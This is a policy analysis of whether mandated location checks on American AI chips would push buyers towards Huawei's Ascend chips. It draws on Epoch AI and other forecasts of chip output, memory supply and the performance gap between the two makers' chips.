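China's memory makers have ample capital. CXMT, China's largest producer of DRAM (the ordinary working memory used to build HBM) and the fourth-largest in the world, raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July. Morgan Stanley thinks it could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). The same article reports that CXMT still lags in yields, equipment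 and HBM. Epoch AI's forecast already assumes a rise from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. It plans to disclose a version whose data pins are packed twice as densely as those in the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The design bonds whole wafers directly to each other, and the alignment this requires could lower yields and raise costs, according to a Russian report, *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). So far the only public details come from a conference programme, which is weak evidence about whether Huawei can manufacture the design in the millions.

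### The gap per chip and the gap in supply

The performance gap is the cost of a unit of computing power on uncovered chips divided by its cost on covered ones. One way to estimate it is to compare chip prices. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell chip, about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia but the same amount of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more out of each chip. The 950DT has no authoritative price, so the 3.4 could easily be wrong.

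The difference per chip is larger. At 4-bit precision, which is very low but suited to running models, the B300's peak speed is 6.75 times the Ascend 950's. Epoch AI expects this gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin replaces Blackwell. McGuire calculated 17 times from the same companies' published plans.

The figure for 2027 depends on when Huawei releases its next chip, the Ascend 960. Huawei says the 960 will double the 950's performance, which would cut the gap to a factor of about nine. McGuire puts its release in the fourth quarter of 2027, and Epoch AI lists the large system built around it for the same quarter. The Russian report puts the chip's release in the first quarter. If the Russian report is right, Huawei would be about half as far behind for most of the year, provided it could make the chips in quantity.

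Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. It will make roughly a quarter as many chips, and its average chip has about a seventh of the computing power on paper. Epoch AI's upper estimate for Huawei's output is 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's position could get worse before it improves. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That estimate excludes chips with slower memory. If Huawei also kept making 750,000 chips like the 950PR every year, it would add about 375,000 H100e, but its total would still be less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

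By 2028 weak processors would be a serious constraint on Huawei, along with the shortage of HBM. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplying these gives Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. For 2028 Epoch expects 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much computing power. Even if Huawei solved its memory shortage, its processors would still be weak, and its Ascend chips won't use its planned fix, stacking one layer of logic on another, until 2030.

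Smuggled memory wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it in 2028. Huawei's output would then rise to the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI calls the scenario implausible.

Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese factories reaches a similar level two years later. If they started 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30 per cent of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Epoch AI describes this as a very rough calculation. That would be less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but still large compared with the roughly 20 million H100e that the whole world owned at the end of 2025.

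### Other forecasts

In McGuire's median forecast, Huawei produces 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, when the computing power of its output falls to 1 per cent of Nvidia's. In his aggressive forecast, Huawei makes twice as many chips, and the computing power of its output equals 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

McGuire, who argues for keeping export controls, assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 in his aggressive case, which he called double the highest public estimates. That was about right. Epoch AI also estimates 800,000, and the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. McGuire underestimated Huawei's volume, but doubling the number of chips barely changed his conclusion because Nvidia's output is so much larger.

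The Institute for Progress is more optimistic about China. Its forecast implies that Chinese companies will have about 3.1 million H100e of Chinese-designed chips in 2027. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at about 1.6 million by the end of 2026. If Huawei supplies 80 per cent of China's domestic computing power, as Epoch assumes, the national total would be about 2 million. Chinese designers would have to add 1.1 million in 2027, which is more than Huawei could add with Chinese HBM in 2028. The forecast can therefore be right only if slower or smuggled memory remains available, or if CXMT and Huawei's domestic rivals grow much faster.

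DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* predicts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136 per cent, and hold about 13 per cent of the world market. That share is far higher than Epoch AI's estimate of under 4 per cent, but it probably counts chips rather than computing power. Huawei accounts for a little over half of the 2.12 million. If that means 1.1 or 1.2 million chips, DIGITIMES expects fewer Huawei chips than Epoch AI does.

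Sales in the first half of 2026 also make Epoch's 1.5 million look ambitious. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in those six months, so Huawei would need to ship over 900,000 in the second half to reach that figure. This is possible if the 950DT arrives on time.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much computing power Chinese chips can provide at one site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and other evidence. The site had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026, and its capacity doubled again in August when another building opened. Its computers use 170 megawatts, and the site cost about $6.4 billion.

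Horinger has about 9 per cent as much computing power as Anthropic's two largest data centres, which together had nearly 900,000 H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. The next large building can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend chips, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill about 76 per cent of it, in line with the reported occupancy of the surrounding district.

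The size of the site matters most for training. If Huawei used all 81,000 H100e at Horinger for one training run and reached 30 per cent of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about five days and one of 10²⁷ operations nearly 16 months, before allowing for breakdowns. Huawei has reported reaching that percentage in a tuned run on about 6,000 chips. Linking chips in separate buildings would probably slow both runs. A developer could therefore train a good model at Horinger, but would fall behind competitors with ten times as much computing power.

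### Chinese chips in the market

Counted by number, Chinese chips have already replaced many Nvidia chips. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, published IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and had 34 per cent of the market, down from 55 per cent for the whole of 2025. Huawei, which had shipped just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, had 28 per cent. Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had another 19 per cent.

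These shares could misrepresent computing power, because IDC doesn't say which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. McGuire puts the H200 at more than six times the power of the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would come to about 110,000 H100e if all were H20s, and about 680,000 if all were H200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips come to roughly 340,000 H100e at the average of Epoch's 2026 mix. So Huawei may have supplied anywhere from half to three times as much computing power as Nvidia through these sales.

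The figures also don't show that buyers prefer Huawei. Washington and Beijing both restrict Nvidia's sales in China, and some buyers have paid smugglers for Nvidia chips.

### Running models and training them

Chinese chips can best replace covered ones in inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A chip running a model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and memory is where Ascend chips come closest to Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT has about half the memory capacity and bandwidth of the GB300, a Blackwell chip. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that matching one Blackwell takes about three to five Ascend chips for inference and eight to ten for training a frontier model. These ratios come from his own modeling, so they are less reliable than measurements of both chips doing the same work.

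The most important test so far is DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026. Huawei said all its Ascend clusters supported the model, and within days ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had approached Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026), which cites Reuters. Limited supply was already holding production back.

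DeepSeek may have enough Ascend chips to serve its own customers. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000, equivalent to some 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham estimates that paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. He thinks 16,000 Ascend chips could in practice handle 11 to 17 trillion a day if most of the work went to V4-Flash, the lighter version of V4, but only 3 to 5 trillion if all of it went to V4-Pro. The allocation therefore looks sufficient for the present mix, which is mostly Flash, but would leave little to spare if customers moved to Pro.

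It is less clear how much Ascend chips contributed to V4's training. Baptista reported for Reuters in April that Huawei said its chips did part of V4-Flash's training. Huawei didn't say which part. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, takes a huge amount of computation and constant communication between chips. Post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, largely consists of running it many times and scoring the answers, so it suits Ascend chips much better. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascend chips could do much of DeepSeek's post-training, and that there is no public evidence that Ascend chips did V4's pre-training.

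Other evidence fits that reading. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and that the method sped up ordinary inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times. DeepSeek released the Nvidia version of the code. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the parameters of the V4 models on a large cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. After Huawei presented its work on V4, the South China Morning Post reported that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

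According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, though Epoch AI thinks it could improve quickly as Chinese developers find and report its faults.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has since trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to return to an earlier saved version. Nobody outside the company can verify this, but Cunningham finds it technically plausible. Meituan said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests they were 910Bs.

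LongCat is smaller than it sounds, because it uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token. Meituan trained it on some 35 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a standard approximation, gives about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 910Bs would need about 33 days for this. Outside tests place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. LongCat is good evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a large model, but not that they can train one at the frontier.

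Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3, a more demanding model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it used as much training text as LongCat. He thinks 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this in about 49 days, or anywhere from 33 to 146 depending on breakdowns and efficiency. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a developer needs, which also includes experiments and post-training.

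A run of 10²⁷ operations would take those 50,000 Ascend chips about five and a half years at the same rate. If Huawei gave a single developer all 320,000 of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, the run would still take more than ten months. Better algorithms could reduce the operations needed, as they have for K3.

### Which users have switched

Buyers in China have replaced only some covered chips with Chinese ones, and they have gone furthest in inference. IDC says government agencies, telecoms companies and internet companies are adopting the specialised Chinese chips that compete with GPUs. Shipments of such chips rose by nearly 80 per cent in a year and overtook GPU shipments in the first half of 2026. A government office that only wants to run an existing model could probably do so entirely on Chinese chips, if it can get them.

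China's leading AI developers have switched to Chinese chips for some tasks, but Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs. ByteDance has sought Huawei's chips while also renting a large Nvidia cluster in Malaysia, so for now it seems to be adding Chinese chips without giving up American ones. Meituan is the clearest case of a company pre-training a large model without Nvidia chips, if its account is accurate.

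The Chinese state can reserve scarce chips for its own project. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, which would be more than enough for one run of 10²⁷ operations.

Chinese chips have replaced almost no covered ones outside China, and Huawei has few to export while it can't fill its orders at home. A cloud company in Malaysia that wanted to avoid a mechanism on Nvidia's chips would struggle to buy a large number of Huawei's Ascend chips today, even if its customers were willing to use them.

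## Whether a mandate speeds the growth of rival chips

Some opponents of a mandate think partial coverage would be worse than none. Buyers who distrust the mechanism would order from Huawei instead, and Huawei would spend the money on better chips. Those chips would win over more buyers, so coverage would shrink every year.

Measured by computing power, a mandate backfires if it creates more uncovered computing power than it keeps from unauthorised users. Suppose location checks stopped 200,000 H100e a year from being smuggled into China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, so China would gain computing power overall only if the mandate raised Huawei's output by more than about 23 per cent. If Huawei were making 12 million H100e a year, a rise of less than 2 per cent would be enough, though smuggling would probably have grown by then too. This calculation leaves out lost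 American sales and influence, which many critics care about just as much.

### Huang, the trade associations and Tiahrt

Jensen Huang's argument is mostly about bans on sales. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December, he said the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. He argued that restrictions on American suppliers give Huawei a protected home market, where it can develop products and technical standards to sell abroad later. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reported that in May he had said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and already exporting its technology.

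Nvidia's Jensen Huang no longer objects to tracking as such. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that Nvidia had deployed its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect and prevent smuggling. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", but he accepted optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Transformer reported that Nvidia saw backdoors and tracking as one problem, because either could cost it the trust of overseas customers. The new requirement suggests that Nvidia now thinks customers will tolerate tracking, although it adopted the requirement under heavy pressure from Congress.

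The trade associations object to the mechanisms themselves. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that rushing to legislate unproven security features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, described how a loss of trust could reduce sales. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Flynn calls foreign customers' present worries about American technology unfounded, but he expects a mandate to make them worse, especially if it led to reporting on what customers run.

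Supporters reply that buyers have little to fear from a location check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check would be added through a software update, use functions already in the chips, and create no new hardware vulnerabilities. Buyers may be more worried about what Congress would add later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law points out that the Senate bill would have two departments study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Huizenga's House text doesn't require a kill switch, but a later Congress could pass a different law. Buyers' distrust is therefore a much stronger argument against operating licences than against location checks.

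### The H20 episode

Beijing has already cited fear of a built-in mechanism when questioning Nvidia about its H20 chip. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on sales to China. Triolo reports in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that in April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia, AMD and Intel that they would need licences for chips it had previously allowed, and that it would normally refuse those licences. Washington later lifted the restriction on the H20. The Cyberspace Administration of China then summoned Nvidia to ask about backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*.

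The Chinese regulator was worried about "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A reposted news report, *Nvidia warns of disaster*, adds that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. By October 2025 Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both reduced-performance chips for the Chinese market, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

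The licence requirement alone explains why legal sales stopped in the spring. The Institute suggests two possible motives for the later ban that are unrelated to backdoors. Beijing may have wanted companies to adopt domestic chips, or it may have wanted leverage to obtain a better Nvidia chip, the B30A.

Fear of a mechanism probably had little effect on how many chips Chinese companies bought. Smugglers found plenty of buyers for Nvidia chips while Washington was blocking the H20, so many customers were not afraid of them. Beijing also let companies buy some licensed Hopper chips in 2026. It seems more likely that Beijing was rationing imports to leave room for domestic chips than that it was convinced Washington could switch the imports off. Chinese companies also remained interested in the terms of sale. Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about proposed American licensing requirements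 for the H200, according to congressional disclosures described in *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026).

But the episode supports part of the critics' case. Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and within months the Chinese regulator was citing American experts against a chip that, according to Nvidia, had no such mechanism. TRT World also links the regulator's questions to the push for geolocation tools. The bill may have given Beijing a public reason for a policy it already wanted. If a mandate came into force, American chips would report their location, and Huawei could truthfully say so to customers in other countries.

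### The satellite precedent

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, bases his case on satellite exports. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies may have helped China improve its rockets, Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons such as missiles. Tiahrt, who voted for the change, now writes in Townhall that it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build a supply chain without American parts and sell "ITAR-free" satellites. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. By then, he says, the Defense and State Departments had concluded that they were harming American industry and national security.

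Tiahrt doesn't say how much market share American manufacturers lost, and a figure alone would not show what caused the loss. The satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, and orders for commercial satellites fell in the following years as the telecoms boom ended. European manufacturers were already serious competitors. A better test would compare American manufacturers' share of sales to foreign operators, which the export rules burdened, with their share of sales to American operators. If both shares had fallen about equally, the rules would probably not be the main cause. The two departments' conclusion is good evidence that the rules did harm, since neither had a commercial stake in finding it, but it doesn't show how much of the lost business the rules caused.

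The satellite precedent fits chips in one important way, because rivals could advertise "tracking-free" chips as easily as "ITAR-free" satellites. But chip buyers have worse alternatives. European companies could build satellites comparable to American ones, and operators that avoided American parts could also use cheap Chinese rockets, which American rules barred from launching satellites with those parts. A customer who avoids Nvidia gets a much weaker chip and has to wait for it.

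The burden on the seller would also differ, because the satellite rules require licensing paperwork for each foreign sale, while a software check would mostly run after delivery. An operating licence that the customer had to renew for years would be more like the satellite rules, and would give rivals more to criticize in their advertising.

Tiahrt's strongest point is that Congress wrote the satellite rules into law, so no administration could adjust them on its own when they went wrong. Huizenga's text partly addresses this with its annual assessment of foreign chips and its waiver. But the conditions for a waiver are demanding, and Commerce might not be able to meet them until foreign chips had already taken a lot of business.

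Tiahrt's evidence about chips is weaker. He points to growth in Huawei's shipments within China, but that happened without any mandate, in a market where the US and Chinese governments both restrict Nvidia's sales. He also criticizes three bills together, and much of the burden he describes comes from new licensing requirements and limits on chipmaking equipment, which are separate from on-chip mechanisms.

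### Whether extra orders would produce extra chips

China's effort to make its own chips is much older than these proposals. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, the year Washington put the company on a trade blacklist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, wrote in January that China's leaders "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He argued that selling them chips in the meantime would only help them, The Korea Times reported.

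Triolo disagrees, at least about the pace. He says American controls have "demonstrably accelerated" Chinese alternatives, and points to the modernisation of China's chip industry since 2022. Losing access to American chips and machines plausibly made the effort more urgent, but he doesn't estimate how fast the industry would have grown without the controls. His evidence also comes from controls that took products away from Chinese buyers, whereas a location check leaves the buyer with the chip. If verification persuaded Washington to allow more sales, as some supporters hope, Triolo's argument would be a reason to support it.

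Huawei also has more orders than it can fill. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu's statement is hard to reconcile with Huang's remark in May that China has all the chips it needs. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

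As long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, an order from Malaysia mostly takes chips away from a customer in China. The world's total computing power not covered by the mandate stays about the same, and China has less of it.

Extra orders can still push up prices. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies. Higher prices give Huawei more to spend on research, so extra demand isn't completely harmless. But shortages of HBM and chipmaking machines limit production more than a lack of money does. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing can anyway guarantee Huawei customers, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. A few more foreign buyers would then make little difference to Huawei's plans.

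But supporters of this reply have underestimated Huawei. In October 2025 the Institute collected forecasts that put Huawei's 2026 output at no more than about 600,000 H100e, on a rough conversion. Epoch AI's current estimate is nearly 50% higher. Much of that output depends on stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, but Huawei found more ways around the shortage than those forecasters expected.

The reply would no longer hold once Huawei had spare capacity and needed customers to fill it. Falling prices, shorter queues and large exports would be signs of this. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86 per cent of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Companies with that much of their home market would have to look abroad for much of their growth. If Chinese factories also grew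 as fast as in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, an extra foreign order might lead to extra production.

These dates make early mechanisms safer than late ones. Location checks under the Chip Security Act could begin around the end of 2027, when supply will probably still limit Huawei. Hardened chips with operating licences might not be widespread until 2032 to 2034, when a "tracking-free" Ascend could be available and good enough for many buyers. Chinese companies could also start investing earlier if they expected a future mandate to bring them export customers, although guaranteed sales at home already give them most of the incentive they need.

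### Buyers in South-East Asia and the Gulf

Malaysia may become the first important foreign customer for Huawei's Ascend chips. In September Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project costing 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). According to the story, which The Business Times published as *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, this would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. The Trump administration had warned in 2025 that using the 910C could violate American export rules. Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear.

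The order would be small next to Huawei's output. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, Epoch AI's assumed price for the 950DT, it would get fewer than 25,000. That is under 2 per cent of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Malaysia's interest also can't be a reaction to a mandate, because none exists yet. The government wants more control over national data and would not welcome a foreign supplier with a hidden off switch. But Washington has given it other reasons to look elsewhere. Chatham House argues that American chip export policy has been so changeable that other countries must be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. Since November, many Malaysian buyers have also needed an American licence for advanced chips, which is a much bigger obstacle than a location check.

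Elsewhere Huawei has prospects but few confirmed sales. The Business Times reports that it is competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and that Trump's officials are working on a rival bid. In June the president of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said Huawei was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Xu said in September that Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them.

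The Business Times names no Gulf state among Huawei's prospective customers. In the region's best-known case, the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to phase out Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Gulf investors who want very large data centres need more chips than Huawei could spare. They would also pay more for electricity, since the Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times the performance per watt of Huawei's 384-chip system. Energy is cheap in the Gulf, so this extra cost matters less there than in most places, and the shortage of chips is probably the stronger deterrent.

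Before any law requires tracking, Nvidia's own requirement for foreign neoclouds will test how much buyers distrust it. A fall in orders would be hard to interpret, because Nvidia accepted limits on its exports in the same announcement, and Commerce's licence rule had taken effect eleven days earlier. Comparing neoclouds with other Nvidia customers in the same countries would help, because those customers face the licence rule but not the tracking requirement. If only the neoclouds started ordering from Huawei, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

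## How the size of the performance gap changes the answer

A buyer who leaves Nvidia to avoid tracking loses some computing power, and so does a Chinese company whose smuggled chips stop working. How much they lose depends on the performance gap between covered and uncovered chips. This reference uses its own simple model, which nobody has tested against data, to show how the gap limits what any mechanism can achieve.

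### One buyer with a fixed budget

Suppose a buyer can't legally buy covered chips and wants as much computing power as possible for a fixed sum of money. The buyer has two options:

- Evade the controls, for example by buying smuggled chips and forging their location replies. A unit of computing power then costs *m* times what a legal buyer pays.
- Buy uncovered chips, which cost *g* times what a legal buyer pays for the same computing power.

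The buyer picks the cheaper option and gets 1/min(*m*, *g*) of what a legal buyer would get for the same money. A mechanism works by raising *m*, but once *m* passes *g*, the buyer switches to uncovered chips and raising *m* further has no effect.

Here is what happens if a mechanism raises *m* from 2 to 5:

| Gap (*g*) | Computing power before (*m* = 2) | Computing power after (*m* = 5) | Cut due to the mechanism |
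|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 83% | None |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | Half |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 60% |

If *g* is 4, doubling the cost of evasion from *m* = 2 to *m* = 4 works as well as a flawless mechanism. A cheap software check that raised *m* from 2 to 3 would cut the buyer's computing power from 50 to 33 per cent of what it would otherwise be, which is two-thirds of the largest cut possible. Hardened chips are worth much more if *g* is 10, because raising *m* keeps reducing the buyer's computing power until *m* reaches 10.

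The top row is close to a real proposal from 2025, when Nvidia was lobbying to sell China the B30A, a chip with about half the speed of its B300 at about half the price. The Institute for Progress estimated that a B30A cluster would cost 1.24 times as much as a B300 cluster with the same total performance. If the US had allowed unlimited sales, hardly anyone in China would have paid double for a smuggled B300, so location checks would have had almost no smuggling to stop.

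### What evasion costs now

The starting value of 2 comes from resale prices. Epoch AI says smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, but it has both prices for only two cases. One dealer resold about $50 million of hardware for $103 million, a ratio of about 2.1, and another resold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, a ratio of about 1.3.

These prices cover only servers. In the Institute's breakdown, servers make up 71 per cent of the cost of a frontier training cluster, networking 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent. If smuggled servers cost double and everything else costs the usual amount, the whole cluster costs 1.7 times as much. But smuggled servers also come without the manufacturer's support, and the buyer may lose money if customs officers seize a shipment, so a value of 2 is reasonable, though probably a little high.

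Smugglers' own costs may be much lower. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated smugglers' break-even prices. At those prices, if smugglers bought small batches through shell companies, their customers would get 20 per cent less performance per dollar than legal buyers, which makes *m* 1.25. If they set up real cloud companies as fronts and bought in bulk, the loss would be 3 per cent. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for the shell-company route runs from 0.4 to 96 per cent.

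If smugglers break even near 1.25 and customers pay 2, much of the price is profit, including payment for risk. If a mechanism raised smugglers' costs, they could at first accept a smaller profit and keep the price the same. The price would rise later if some of them left the trade. So supporters can't assume that $10,000 of extra cost per chip will add $10,000 to what buyers pay.

### Which gap to use

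Published figures for Nvidia's lead over Huawei range from zero to a factor of 25 because they measure different things. In the table below, the per-watt figure is the Institute's comparison of Blackwell servers with Huawei's older 910C system. The other figures are from Epoch AI, which compares the B300 with the Ascend 950, and Nvidia's 2026 output with Huawei's.

| Measure | Nvidia's lead | Where it matters most |
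|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per chip | 6.75 times | Buyers who can get or house only so many chips |
| Arithmetic per dollar | 3.4 times | Training on a fixed budget |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | None | Running models on a fixed budget |
| Arithmetic per watt | 2.5 times | Sites short of electricity |
| Total computing power produced | About 25 times | Comparing countries |

The model uses the cost of a unit of computing power, so per-dollar figures are the right starting point. Per-chip figures exaggerate what a buyer loses by using a weaker chip, because weaker chips usually cost less. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that the B300 was 23.6 times as powerful as the H20 but offered only 5.16 times as much performance per dollar. Compared with the H200, the B300 was 3.54 times as powerful and offered 2.57 times as much performance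 per dollar.

A buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that actors without high-end chips would try to use larger quantities of lower-grade ones, and Huawei has designed its systems to do this. Its CloudMatrix links 384 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack links 72. This quarter, Huawei plans to ship a system that links 8,192 chips. Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that when he worked on the question in government, analysts assumed China could combine weak chips without any loss.

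That assumption favors China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't give all 8,192 chips full-speed links to one another, so data that travels between distant chips may pass through congested parts of the network. Using a larger number of weaker chips also leads to more interruptions. If every chip is equally likely to fail, a cluster with 6.75 times as many chips will have 6.75 times as many interruptions.

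The Institute's cost breakdown gives a rough idea of what a large Ascend cluster costs. For the B30A, the Institute assumed that networking costs rise in line with the number of chips, and this accounted for most of the extra 24 per cent. By the same method, servers for an Ascend 950 cluster would cost 3.4 times as much as for a B300 cluster that does the same arithmetic, and networking would cost 6.75 times as much. Energy would cost 2.5 times as much if the 950 is no more efficient than the 910C. The total would then be 3.9 times the cost of the B300 cluster. If weaker chips need proportionally cheaper links, networking would cost the same for both clusters and the total would be 2.9 times.

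Software widens the gap. If Ascends reach 30 per cent of their peak speed, as in Huawei's tuned training run, and an Nvidia cluster reaches 40 per cent, the gap for training is between 3.8 and 5.3. Cunningham's estimates of how many Ascends it takes to match one Blackwell imply a similar gap of 4 to 5 for training, and 1.5 to 2.5 for running models, if an Ascend costs half as much as a B300, as Epoch AI assumes.

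All of these figures depend on uncertain prices. Epoch AI puts the B300 at about $40,000, but at the Institute's figure of $53,000, the per-dollar gap would fall from 3.4 to 2.5. If Epoch's assumed $20,000 for the 950DT was the price before Huawei's recent 60 per cent increase, the gap is now 5.4. The gap also depends on numerical precision, since Epoch's 3.4 is for 4-bit arithmetic. For the 8-bit arithmetic on which H100e is based, it is only about 2.5, because the B300 gains more from very low precision than the 950DT does.

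A fair guess at the present gap is therefore about 4 for training and 1.5 for running models. If a mechanism raised *m* from 2 to 5, a buyer who wanted to train a model would lose half of its computing power. A buyer who only wanted to run models would lose nothing, because it could already do better with Huawei's chips than with smuggled ones, provided Huawei had enough to sell.

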